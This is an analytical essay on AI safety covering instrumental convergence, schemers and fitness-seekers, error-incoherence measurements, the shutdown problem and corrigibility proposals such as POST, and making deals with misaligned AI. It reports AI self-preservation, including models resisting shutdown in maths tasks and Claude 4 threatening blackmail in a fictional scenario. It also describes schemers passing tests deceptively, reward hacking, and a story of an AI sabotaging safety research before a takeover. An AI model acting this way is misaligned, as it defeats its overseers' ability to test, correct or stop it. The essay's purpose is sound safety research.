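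Knowing a coherent agent's goal helps more with predicting outcomes than with predicting individual actions. An amateur playing a strong chess program cannot reliably predict its moves, since anyone who could would play as well as the program. But the amateur can confidently predict a loss, because the program aims to win and is much better at chess. Greater skill makes the outcome more certain, even though it makes the moves harder to predict.

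The same applies to the hypothetical single-goal agent, which wants as much computing power as possible over thirty years. An observer who knows this goal can predict which trades the agent will accept, but not how it will negotiate or which contracts it will use. The prediction also depends on details of the goal, such as its time span. If the goal covered only three years, the agent would turn down a data centre due in five.

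The habit bundle is almost the reverse. Its next action is easy to predict in a familiar situation, because it offers a discount whenever a customer mentions leaving. But it does not reliably steer towards any outcome, so even an observer who has seen all its habits cannot predict where it will end up after a year of unfamiliar situations.

### A utility function for any behaviour

An observer who doesn't know an agent's goal might try to infer it from what the agent does. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, explains in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) why this gets nowhere without further assumptions. Take any policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for every possible history, and define

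U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 on U at every step, and an agent that ever acts differently scores less, so the agent's policy maximizes U. Such a U exists for any policy, even one that always picks the action whose name starts with "A".

Such a function is useless for prediction, because nobody can write it down without already knowing the behaviour. Suppose a robot has turned left at each of its first 100 steps. One utility function gives it 1 for every left turn. Another gives it 1 for turning left in the first 100 steps and for turning right after that. Both fit the record, but the first predicts a left turn at step 101 and the second predicts a right turn.

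To predict what the agent will do, an observer therefore has to make assumptions about its goal. The observer might assume that the agent cares about the state of the world rather than its own movements, that it cares about the same things in every context, and that its goal is fairly simple. Shah expects an agent that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to usually be goal-directed, because people or training processes can explicitly represent only a fairly simple function. The goal of having as much computing power as possible in thirty years fits all three assumptions and rules out most of the things an agent could do.

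The common worry that a slightly wrong utility function would lead to catastrophe also depends on these restrictions. Shah imagines a slightly wrong but harmless function that mistakenly gives a score of 1 instead of 0 to a history in which he stubs his toe. The worry makes sense for an agent whose simple, far-reaching goal misspecifies a broad concept, such as what people value.

### Do most goals lead to power?

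Even without knowing a coherent agent's goal, an observer might be able to predict some of its means. Money, computing power and continued operation are useful for almost anything. This is the idea behind the instrumental convergence thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated in 2012. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who use the thesis to predict disaster run together three claims:

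- **Goal realization:** some things, such as resources, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- **Goal pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic goal pursuit:** they are likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Most people want some money, but hardly anyone tries to rule the world.

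The AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the thesis in 2021. A much simplified example shows how their argument works. An agent can shut down for good, or stay on and settle in one of two rooms. We can assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to these three final states in six orders. Shutting down has the highest reward in two of these orders, so the agent prefers to stay on in the other four. With ten rooms, it would prefer to stay on in ten elevenths of the orders. Their theorem covers much more complicated environments, but it also relies on counting how many rearrangements of the rewards favour the choice that leaves more options open.

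In reply, Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. Once in Dreamland, the agent can never leave. If Dreamland had twenty states and there were still ten rooms, two thirds of the reward orders would favour Dreamland. If counting reward orders were a good way to predict behaviour, developers could therefore make AI safe by adding enough harmless states. But a sensible agent would more likely treat all of Dreamland as much the same as being shut down. We could then learn little about what it will do from the number of states, and the original argument has the same problem.

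He also objects that developers don't pick goals at random. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but it doesn't follow that someone who wants to help her could easily have wanted to rob her instead. This objection is convincing, but market competition doesn't select goals at random either, and it could favour agents whose goals call for expansion.

Thorstad is also sceptical that advanced AI would misunderstand its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. This shows the model can recognize a bad plan, but it is weak evidence about what an agent would do partway through a long task. An AI hiding its goals would also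 give the same answer.

Other philosophers find some truth in the thesis. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that power is to some extent useful for a wide range of goals, but an observer often cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its goals. For example, whether a large budget or a large audience gives an agent more power depends on whether it needs to buy things or persuade people. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

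In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow finds that even agents with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping the desires they have. According to Thorstad, Gallow also finds a bias towards keeping options open, but argues that disempowering people might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a 2025 paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, disputes the classic prediction that agents will try to preserve their goals, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require them to.

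These objections matter for a coherent agent whose goal nobody knows. An observer has some reason to expect such an agent to seek resources, but cannot say how many it will seek or what it would sacrifice to get them. The objections don't make the single-goal agent any less worrying, because its goal is computing power itself.

### Expansion without a plan

The instrumental convergence thesis doesn't apply to an agent with no overall goal. Shah points out that the classic argument for it starts from the assumption that an AI has goals. Selection is a more direct reason to expect merely expansive agents to grow.

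Suppose vendors try 100 new habits in their agents, and five of them happen to make clients renew and extend an agent's budget. If vendors keep building on the agents that clients renew, those five habits will become common. An observer can predict this without knowing which five they are or assuming that any agent understands why budgets are useful. The prediction only requires that later versions inherit the habits and that clients keep rewarding the same results.

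It is harder to predict where, when and how a particular agent will gain resources. If a client switches from monthly to quarterly reports, the habit bundle's requests for more budget fall from twelve a year to four. The single-goal agent would notice the lost opportunities and ask at some other time. The habit bundle would not, but a later version might ask in meetings if versions that did so happened to win more renewals. Selection can also get around the obstacle, but over product generations rather than through one agent's planning.

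Forecasts of a population can also fail if they consider only the traits that clients pay for, as when accuracy collapsed in the market that charged for tokens. A regulator could therefore correctly predict that the agents that spread will be good at keeping customers, but fail to predict what else those agents will do.

### Three motives behind the same behaviour

The single-goal agent and the habit bundle are extremes. The behavioral selection model, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* summarizes and develops, adds a third type of AI and explains why all three could do well in training. Redwood Research is an organization that studies AI safety. The model applies selection to what happens inside one AI system:

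1. An AI contains many cognitive patterns, which are pieces of its computation that influence what it does. A pattern might be a rule of thumb, a drive or a long-term goal.
2. During training, these patterns lead the AI to act, and the training process scores the results.
3. Training strengthens the patterns that led to high-scoring actions and weakens the others. A pattern therefore gains or loses influence according to the behaviour it causes.
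4. Developers then test the AI and decide whether to deploy it. If they reject it, its patterns have no influence in deployment.
5. The fittest patterns are those that end up with the most influence over what the deployed AI does.

An action leads to reward, reward leads to influence in deployment, and influence has consequences in the world. An AI's motives can concern different points on this causal chain.

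A **fitness-seeker** has the goal of gaining influence in deployment, or a close cause of it, such as reward. A **schemer** has a goal, often in the distant future, that influence would help it achieve, and it performs well in training as a step towards that goal. A **kludge** has a mix of drives that aren't aimed at reward or influence but together produce behaviour that training favours.

In these terms, the single-goal agent is a schemer and the habit bundle is a kludge. In a hypothetical case, all three types might ask a client for more budget. Their behavior differs once the client replies that it will end the contract next month whatever happens, and that nobody will score the agent's remaining work.

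| Type | Why it asks for more budget | What it might do in the last month |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Asking tends to earn a high score | Do little, or look for some other way to be scored |
| Schemer | The budget serves a long-term goal | Use its remaining access to help that goal |
| Kludge | It has reached the end of the report | Ask again at the end of the next report |

Kludges, fitness-seekers and schemers can all behave almost equally well in training, so selection on behaviour doesn't determine which one emerges. Redwood Research argues that training may favour something simpler than a kludge, because a single goal is useful in every context and is therefore reinforced more often than a drive that is only active in some. It also argues that a fitness-seeker needs less reasoning than a schemer, which has to keep working out that good performance serves its long-term goal. If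 that extra step makes no difference during training, it might fade away.

These reasons to expect one type more than another are far from decisive. Training changes an AI gradually, so various useful drives might form before any general goal does. Redwood Research thinks real motives will probably be a mix of these types.

Even the word "fitness-seeker" covers several types of AI that need different predictions. One wants a high reward for the whole training episode. Another cares only about what happens after each action. Its target is the return, which training uses to decide how strongly to reinforce an action:

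Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + ...

Here Gₜ is the return on the action at step t, rₜ is the reward at that step, and γ is a discount factor that can give later rewards less weight. If all the reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, every action has the same return, so an agent that cares about the episode's total reward behaves like one that cares only about the return on its current action. Suppose instead that rewards come at several steps, and the second action could gain an extra 4 points by cancelling 5 points already awarded for the first. The agent that cares about the total would refuse, because it would lose a point overall, but the other agent would accept. The other agent wants something different at each step, so it can be temporally inconsistent even when its aim is very simple.

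A third type, the influence-seeker, wants to be the AI that developers deploy, and will give up reward if that helps. Its behaviour is harder to tell apart from a schemer's, but it usually looks ahead only as far as the end of the current selection process or deployment. Predictions about any fitness-seeker depend on how far ahead it looks. An agent has little time for an ambitious plan if it thinks an episode ends when it submits a piece of code, and much more if it regards its entire deployment as one episode.

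### Whether AI models fail consistently

Hägele and colleagues provide some evidence about how models fail. They measure error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variance.

For programming, the researchers ran each model 30 times on 500 software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark and recorded which automatic checks its code passed. If a model passes a check in a fraction p of its runs, the error for that check is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p).

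Suppose a program has to pass two checks, and a model passes one of them in 15 of 30 runs and the other in none. Averaged over the two checks, the error is (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. The squared bias is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625 and the variance is (0.25 + 0)/2 = 0.125. Error-incoherence is 0.125/0.75, or about 0.17. The error on the check that the model never passes counts entirely as bias, even if the model is unable to pass it.

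The other tests included difficult science questions (GPQA), general knowledge questions (MMLU), and questions such as whether the model would accept changes to its goals. The main models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with up to 32 billion parameters. These were leading models in the summer of 2025, but much more capable ones have since replaced them.

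The clearest result is that error-incoherence rose with the length of the models' reasoning. This held across all the main settings when the researchers grouped questions by reasoning length. In programming, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions. Questions that prompt longer reasoning tend to be harder, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting each model's attempts into a shorter and a longer half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer one.

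The results on model size are mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As size increased, their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions and more erratic on the hardest ones, although the second trend was noisy. The errors of Google's Gemma 3 models also tended to become more erratic with size on the hardest general knowledge questions, but those of Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

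The researchers also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that steps towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Increasing the size of these models reduced bias much faster than variance. The models learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to follow a long path to it reliably. A small survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, first published in 2023 also suggested that people see more intelligent entities as less coherent.

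Hägele and colleagues take this as evidence that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained them to pursue. They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown.

The main difficulty with this reading is that error-incoherence differs from the usual sense of incoherence. A model that hardly ever fails can still score close to 1, and the score doesn't measure how it behaves when it succeeds. Such a model could be a very competent agent that has a harmful goal but gives the right answers in tests. A broken program that always prints the same wrong answer has no goal, yet it scores 0, the most coherent score possible.

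Bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a wrong goal. The small models in the optimization experiment consistently missed the target because they lacked the ability to hit it. This makes it risky to treat a fall in bias as evidence that larger models learn the right goals first. The measure also misses context-dependence, the kind of incoherence that matters most for the habit bundle, because repeating one task never reveals the agent's conflicting drives.

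The measure is still somewhat relevant to the danger of a coherent agent. An AI that openly pursued one wrong goal during a test should tend to fail in the same direction each time, so erratic failures are some evidence that an AI is not doing this. They are much weaker evidence that it is not a schemer performing well on purpose.

The experiments also leave it unclear why longer reasoning goes with more erratic errors. Comparing attempts at the same question controls for its difficulty, but something else about the question could be responsible. Perhaps a short argument can plausibly support only one of the four answers, while a long one can support any of them. Longer attempts would then give more varied answers, whichever model produced them. It is doubtful that length alone is the cause, because error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4 when the researchers gave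 the models a larger reasoning budget.

### What tests before deployment can reveal

Repeating the same test shows how much an agent varies from run to run, but finding the drives of a kludge requires testing it in many different situations. If a harmful drive becomes active in one situation out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 randomly chosen situations has about a 10% chance of finding it, and a test of 30,000 has about a 95% chance. More testing helps because a kludge has no general motive to behave better when someone is watching. But developers can only sample situations they know how to create, and an agent that spreads will keep meeting new ones.

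By contrast, a schemer that can recognize a test will behave well in all 30,000 situations, and its good behavior won't help developers much in predicting what it would do with a real chance to gain power. To learn about its goal, they would need a test it cannot recognize, or evidence that doesn't depend on its choosing to misbehave.

Redwood Research discusses "honest tests" for fitness-seekers, in which developers truthfully offer an AI full control over its own training in an isolated environment and watch whether it sets its reward to the maximum. An AI that cares only about reward in the current episode should accept, even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it. An influence-seeker or a schemer should decline, because it wants to be deployed. An aligned AI would also decline, so passing the test by declining doesn't show which of these three an AI is.

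The test also depends on trust, because a reward-seeker may decline if it suspects that the developers will interrupt it and train against whatever it did. Developers could try to build a reputation for honesty with their AI systems, but Redwood Research is unsure that this would work. Developers can also keep some of their best checks out of training and use them later to look for reward hacking (earning a high score in ways the developers did not intend). These checks can show that something is wrong with an AI, but they may not show which type it is.

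Whether good behaviour continues after deployment depends partly on what a fitness-seeker believes. Some might always act as though they were still in training, however strong the evidence against it, so their behaviour in tests would be a fairly good guide to their behaviour in use. Others might care less about being scored once they believe that nobody is scoring them, so their other motives would have more influence. Those motives could be better or worse than fitness-seeking, and the tests would have shown little of them.

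Testing can also change which type of AI a developer ends up with. If developers train against every failure they find, they select for systems that pass, including those that have learned to distrust honest tests or to protect their chances of deployment. Developers can avoid this by not training on their tests, but if their methods keep producing misaligned AI, they will keep finding misalignment and have nothing they can safely sell. Redwood Research expects competition to push some of them into training against the warning signs anyway, or into deploying an AI they know is misaligned.

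## Whether each kind of agent can be corrected or shut down

Developers who deploy an AI they don't fully trust are relying on being able to fix it later, or at least to switch it off. An AI is corrigible if it doesn't resist correction, modification or shutdown by the people responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, also wanted the agent not to deceive or manipulate its programmers, to tend to repair its safety measures if they break, and to build other agents only if people can shut those down too. Expected utility maximizers fell short of this even in the simplest case, a single shutdown button.

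### Why a coherent agent would avoid shutdown

Say the single-goal agent expects to end up with V units of computing power if it keeps running and W units if someone shuts it down. If it leaves the shutdown button alone, the chance that someone presses it is g. By spending c units, the agent can lower that chance to f. Interfering then changes its expected utility by

(g − f)(V − W) − c

Let V be 100, W be 0, g be 20%, f be 1% and c be 5. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 0.8 × 100 = 80. Interfering has 0.99 × 100 − 5 = 94, so the agent interferes.

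The same reasoning applies if the units are cups of coffee. As the AI researcher Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're ...". This is instrumental convergence applied to shutdown, and it doesn't require any fear of death. But if the agent expected only 20 units from running on, it would leave the button alone, because interfering would gain it 0.19 × 20 = 3.8 units and lose it 5. If W were larger than V, it would want people to press the button.

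### Why simple fixes fail

A penalty for interfering raises c, but Soares and colleagues object that the agent keeps its original reason to interfere, so it will look for ways to influence its programmers that the penalty's wording doesn't cover. They compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to counteract the heating coil.

Making the agent unsure about its goal doesn't help enough either. If programmers told an agent to maximize people's inner satisfaction and left it to find out what satisfies them, it might study whether opiates or stimulants work better and change its plans accordingly. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it would have no doubt that it should maximize inner satisfaction, which is the part the programmers got wrong.

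Programmers could instead reward the agent for shutting down when someone presses the button, which raises W. If the reward is too small, the agent will still try to prevent a press. If it is too large, the agent will try to cause one, perhaps by doing something harmful enough to alarm people. The same worry applies to Vincent Conitzer's more recent idea, described in *The Law of Stop* (2026), of building an agent whose primary goal is to be switched off. An agent would be indifferent to whether the button is pressed only if W equaled V, and V changes whenever the agent has good or bad luck.

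Stuart Armstrong, one of Soares's co-authors, devised a correction that keeps the two sides equal. In a simplified form, the agent's utility is

U = Uₙ if nobody presses the button
U = Uₛ + k(a) if somebody does

where k(a) = E[Uₙ | not pressed, a] − E[Uₛ | pressed, a]

Here, a is what the agent does before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button, Uₙ is its normal goal, and Uₛ is a goal that rewards shutting down. The correction k(a) gives the agent, on average, whatever it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button. This agent shuts down on command, and it won't accept any loss in its normal goal just to change the chance of a press.

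Unfortunately, the agent also won't make any effort to ensure that the machines it builds obey the shutdown button. If it writes software to run a building site, and a version that ignores shutdown commands is even slightly more convenient, it will choose that version.

The correction also gives the agent a reason to press its own button. Suppose the agent gets 10 units of utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 0.5 × 10 = 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent's expected utility given no press would be 10, and the correction would give it the same 10 after a press. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though this doesn't make heads any more likely. An agent that couldn't reach its button might instead commit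 to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button.

Soares and colleagues had no solution that met all their requirements, and suggested that one might have to abandon utility maximization altogether.

### Thornley's theorems

The difficulty isn't confined to expected utility maximizers, as Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, showed. He defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His first theorem covers any agent that meets six conditions:

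- Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- It looks at least one step ahead and judges an action by what it predicts it would do next.
- It doesn't care about tampering with the button as such, only about what follows.
- It doesn't mind shifts of probability between things it is indifferent between.
- Its preferences are transitive.
- It prefers one outcome to another exactly when it also prefers a higher chance of the first.

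Such an agent will reliably try to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers to keep running, or try to get the button pressed if it prefers to shut down. It might therefore leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two outcomes.

The second theorem shows that this will seldom happen if the agent's preferences are complete. Thornley imagines an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts before either an early or a late shutdown, and that prefers more facts to fewer for a given shutdown time. If its preferences are complete, it must be indifferent between two outcomes whenever it prefers neither, and any improvement to one of them breaks the tie. For example, if it is indifferent between 3 facts with early shutdown and 2 with late shutdown, it must prefer 4 with early shutdown to 2 with late. Each early outcome can therefore tie with at most one late outcome.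 The agent can be indifferent about at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs, so in at least 30 it has a reason to influence the button.

The third theorem shows that having to give something up won't always deter an agent from tampering with the button. If an agent will, in at least one case, accept less now for more later, then in some cases it will also accept less now to influence the button later. The more patient the agent is, the more it will give up. This problem is hard to avoid because an agent with no patience at all would be of little use.

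Given these theorems, developers can be sure that an agent will leave the button alone only if it breaks at least one of the conditions. They could try training it to dislike tampering, but Thornley doubts they could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough, because they understand little about what happens inside trained systems.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that the first theorem leaves out the request to shut down. His dog would rather eat the disgusting things it picks up on walks, but it drops them when told. Similarly, an agent may prefer to keep running until people ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop. An urgent request is also evidence, so the agent should take more seriously the possibility that it is about to cause a disaster.

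How much this helps depends on the agent's goal. Suppose an agent cares about human welfare, and a request convinces it that continuing to run has a 30% chance of causing a disaster valued at −400 and a 70% chance of achieving 100. V falls from 100 to 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50, so the agent now prefers to shut down. But the single-goal agent cares about a disaster only if it would reduce its computing power. It mainly learns from the request that someone is about to press the button. If g rises from 20% to 90%, the agent's gain from interfering rises from 14 to 0.89 × 100 − 5 = 84, so the request gives it more reason to resist.

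*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) showed that an AI can have a reason to avoid shutdown even when it wants the same outcome as a perfectly rational person, if they don't see the whole situation. For example, an AI with information that the person lacks may expect the person to switch it off by mistake. Thorstad's argument is more convincing about emergencies. He thinks people who predict catastrophe haven't yet shown that an agent would ignore an emphatic warning.

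### A deliberate gap in preferences

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes breaking the completeness condition by training agents to have "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", or POST. A trajectory is an agent's whole sequence of states and actions. A POST agent prefers a good report to a bad one if it would shut down at the same time either way, but it has no preference between any two outcomes with different shutdown times. As with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, improving one of the two outcomes doesn't create a preference.

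POST and some other conditions together imply that the agent is neutral, which means roughly that it won't give anything up to shift probability from one shutdown time to another. When two gambles could lead to the same shutdown times, a neutral agent compares them separately for each time. If one gamble is better for at least one time and no worse for any other, the agent chooses it, however likely each time is.

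For example, an agent might have to write a legal brief that someone will score from 0 to 10. It could spend some of its effort on a script that makes late shutdown more likely, but the brief would be worse.

| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just write the brief | 65% chance, score 3 | 35% chance, score 9 | 5.10 |
| Write the script too | 25% chance, score 1 | 75% chance, score 7 | 5.50 |

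An agent that maximizes its expected score writes the script, because the script's expected score is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 7 = 5.50. A neutral agent writes only the brief, because the script lowers the score from 3 to 1 if shutdown comes early and from 9 to 7 if it comes late.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, trained agents towards POST with a special reward. An agent faces the same task 32 times, and the more often it has already chosen a given shutdown time, the less it earns for choosing it again. It therefore does best by varying its shutdown time and working well whichever time it picks. The researchers measured neutrality by the entropy of those choices:

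Neutrality = −Σ p(l) log₂ p(l)

where p(l) is the probability of ending up with shutdown time l. With two possible times, an even split scores 1 and always choosing the same time scores 0. They measured usefulness as the share of the available score that an agent achieves, given its shutdown time.

The first test used agents that collected coins on a grid and could press a button to delay shutdown. On grids they hadn't seen before, agents trained with the special reward scored about 0.75 for neutrality, while agents trained with an ordinary reward scored 0. The agents trained with the special reward were also 11% or 17% more useful, depending on the training algorithm, which surprised the researchers.

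The researchers then trained four language models with between 8 and 20 billion parameters on 2,048 written choices about when to shut down. On 7 October 2026 they posted corrected results in *Towards shutdownable agents*, after finding that the order of the options had partly driven some of the earlier results. In the corrected results, neutrality rose to between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with at most 0.06 after ordinary training, and usefulness stayed at 0.99 or higher. Turning down offers like the script was a harder test, because the models' training had included no gambles. The next table gives the share of answers in which the models paid to influence shutdown. In the "small gain" questions, paying raised the expected score by only 0.25 to 0.6 points.

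| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, POST training | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, POST training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The training carried over only partly, and all four models still gave something up to influence shutdown in most of their answers on the main test. They probably didn't just become more random, because randomness would push answers towards 50%, and two of the models fell below that when the gain was small. But these are small models answering questions about imaginary shutdowns, so the results are weak evidence of how a much more capable agent would treat a real one.

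One of the control tests also points to a limit of neutrality itself. When influencing shutdown raised the score for at least one of the two shutdown times and lowered it for neither, the POST-trained models chose to influence it in 95% to 100% of answers. This is what neutrality requires, since it only rules out accepting a lower score to influence shutdown. A neutral sales agent will still take access to more servers if this makes it better at its work no matter when it shuts down, even if it also makes the agent harder to switch off.

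### Can the gap be exploited, and would it last?

The standard objection to incomplete preferences is that someone could exploit them, as with the swaps of the egg and the album. A POST agent might trade early shutdown with a score of 5 for late shutdown with a score of 9, and then trade that for early shutdown with a score of 4. Under Thornley's policy, the agent never chooses an option that ranks strictly below one it has already turned down. This blocks the second trade, but the agent has to remember what it has turned down, which may be difficult if several copies share the work.

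A harder objection is that the agent may have a reason to close the gap. Suppose that tomorrow it will face one of two situations, each with a 50% chance:

- In the first, it can swap early shutdown with a score of 1 for late shutdown with a score of 9.
- In the second, it can swap late shutdown with a score of 2 for early shutdown with a score of 8.

The agent has no preference about either swap by itself. But if it commits today to making both, the chance of each shutdown time stays at 50%, while its score rises from 1 to 8 if shutdown comes early and from 2 to 9 if it comes late. Neutrality therefore requires the agent to commit. If it then meets the first situation, it will delay its shutdown as an ordinary maximizer would.

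A defender of POST can reply that this commitment doesn't reduce the overall chance of early shutdown. The agent also has no reason to spend resources hiding the commitment, or hiding any helpers it builds that lack the gap, so people would have a good chance of noticing. This reply is reasonable about the agent's average behaviour, but it does little to help someone who needs to stop the agent in the first situation.

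Thorstad objects that neutrality also makes agents worse at their work. Suppose an agent on a grid has time to collect more coins only if it presses a button that delays shutdown. A neutral agent presses it about half the time, no matter how many coins it would gain. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that expected score would be closer to what people normally mean by usefulness, but an agent that maximized it would violate POST. In a competitive market, clients might well prefer a rival agent that always presses the button, so vendors would have a reason to train neutrality out of their agents.

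The gap Thornley wants lies only between outcomes with different shutdown times, and everywhere else the agent can be as consistent as its developers like. The incoherence that competition might produce is different, because the habit bundle's conflicts lie wherever its habits happened to form. The bundle may work against itself over budgets yet always keep its copies running. Thornley notes that developers could perhaps train useful agents with non-transitive preferences, but he finds it hard to see how this would make them safe to shut down.

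### Correcting a bundle of habits

In some ways, the habit bundle should be easier to correct than the single-goal agent. Thornley's first theorem doesn't apply to an agent that responds to familiar situations without looking ahead. If the vendor retrains the habit bundle to stop asking for more budget in its monthly reports, its other habits won't make it resist the change. The single-goal agent would have a reason to resist any retraining that changed its goal, because the retrained agent would no longer pursue the original one. It might also pretend that the retraining had worked until it was strong enough to resist openly.

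But a habit can get in the way of shutdown without any goal behind it. Suppose one version of the bundle happened to restart any copy that stopped in the middle of a job. Clients liked the reliability, so the vendor kept the habit. The agent now also restarts copies that somebody stopped on purpose, because it doesn't distinguish them from copies that crashed. Disabling the restarts solves the problem for now, since the bundle, unlike the single-goal agent, won't search for another way to keep its copies running.

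Stopping an agent can do damage, whether or not it resists. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent in charge of heavy machinery should do when someone presses its shutdown button, since halting everything at once could endanger people nearby. *The Law of Stop* notes that a different shutdown design works only if the systems around the agent can cope with the change. This matters for merely expansive agents because clients may have built the most successful ones into many of their daily operations.

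A fix that works in one context may also fail in another. If the restart habit appears in 40 kinds of situation, and retraining has an independent 95% chance of removing it from each, the chance of removing it from all 40 is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

Researchers disagree about how far training shapes behaviour in new situations. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar model an agent that is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs perfectly in training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to keep operating, such an agent will probably keep operating. Thorstad finds the assumption implausible, since an AI that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one just because it has never seen one before. Current models do apply what they learned to new cases, as he says, but the POST training results suggest that they do so unevenly, and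 a context-dependent agent is one that does so badly.

The habit bundle also has no single goal to repair. If developers could find and replace the single-goal agent's goal, its behaviour would change in every situation, including untested ones. If they remove the bundle's discount habit, some other habit will take over when a customer mentions leaving, and they won't know which one until it happens.

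### Self-preservation or finishing the task?

Experiments on language models show behaviour that could come from either kind of agent. In the most comprehensive one that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models maths problems to solve. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. All three date from 2025, and more capable models have since replaced them.

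In these runs, nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they told it to comply even if this interrupted its task, and to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

The models had a task to finish and may simply have finished it, though some people might see a drive for self-preservation in what they did. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested whether unclear instructions were to blame. When they explained to three leading models that complying meant continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown would wipe them out and make way for a more capable system.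 This is good evidence against self-preservation, since a model that valued its own survival should have resisted more, if anything. It is weaker evidence against a drive to get the problems solved, because a more capable replacement could solve them too.

Another experiment is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude 4 access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown, which goes well beyond carrying on with a list of problems. We can't tell from one invented scenario whether the model would act the same way elsewhere.

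Thorstad thinks none of this supports strong conclusions about catastrophe. Schlatter's team studied one harmless task, and most of the resistance that survived clearer instructions came from a single model. That is a fair reading, but even harmless resistance can help show what kind of agent is behind it. Researchers could learn more by ordering the shutdown after the last problem. A model whose only goal is to solve its problems should then comply, while one that values its own survival should still resist. A model with a habit of persisting might do either, depending on whether the situation looked like an unfinished job. Until someone can tell these cases apart, operators have to check each agent separately, since the instruction that worked on GPT-5 in every run failed on Grok 4 in most runs.

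## Whether people can make deals with each kind of agent

Developers who can't be sure of correcting an AI or shutting it down may still be able to make a deal with it. The AI would behave safely, do useful work or reveal that it is misaligned, and people would give it something in return, perhaps much later. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* illustrates the idea with a story set in 2028. An AI company uses a model called CoCo-Q to write its software. CoCo-Q would like to dominate the future but knows that it is too weak, so it mostly does its job and occasionally sabotages safety research. The company never finds out. In December it deploys a stronger model, CoCo-R, which is also misaligned, and AI eventually takes over. This doesn't benefit CoCo-Q either, unless CoCo-R happens to share its goals.

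A deal might have prevented the takeover. The company could have promised a donation to a foundation whose trustees would further CoCo-Q's interests, since an AI can't own property or enforce a contract itself. In return, CoCo-Q would have shown how it was misaligned, stopped its sabotage and reported the security holes it had found. Most of the money would have stayed invested until people had better tools for checking stored records to see whether CoCo-Q had kept its side of the deal.

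### Gains and trust

Whether people can make a deal with an AI depends on how much the AI gains, how much people gain, how far the AI trusts people to keep their side of the deal, and how far people can trust the AI to keep its side. These four factors combine roughly as a product, so a generous offer can make up for limited trust, but there is no deal if any factor is zero.

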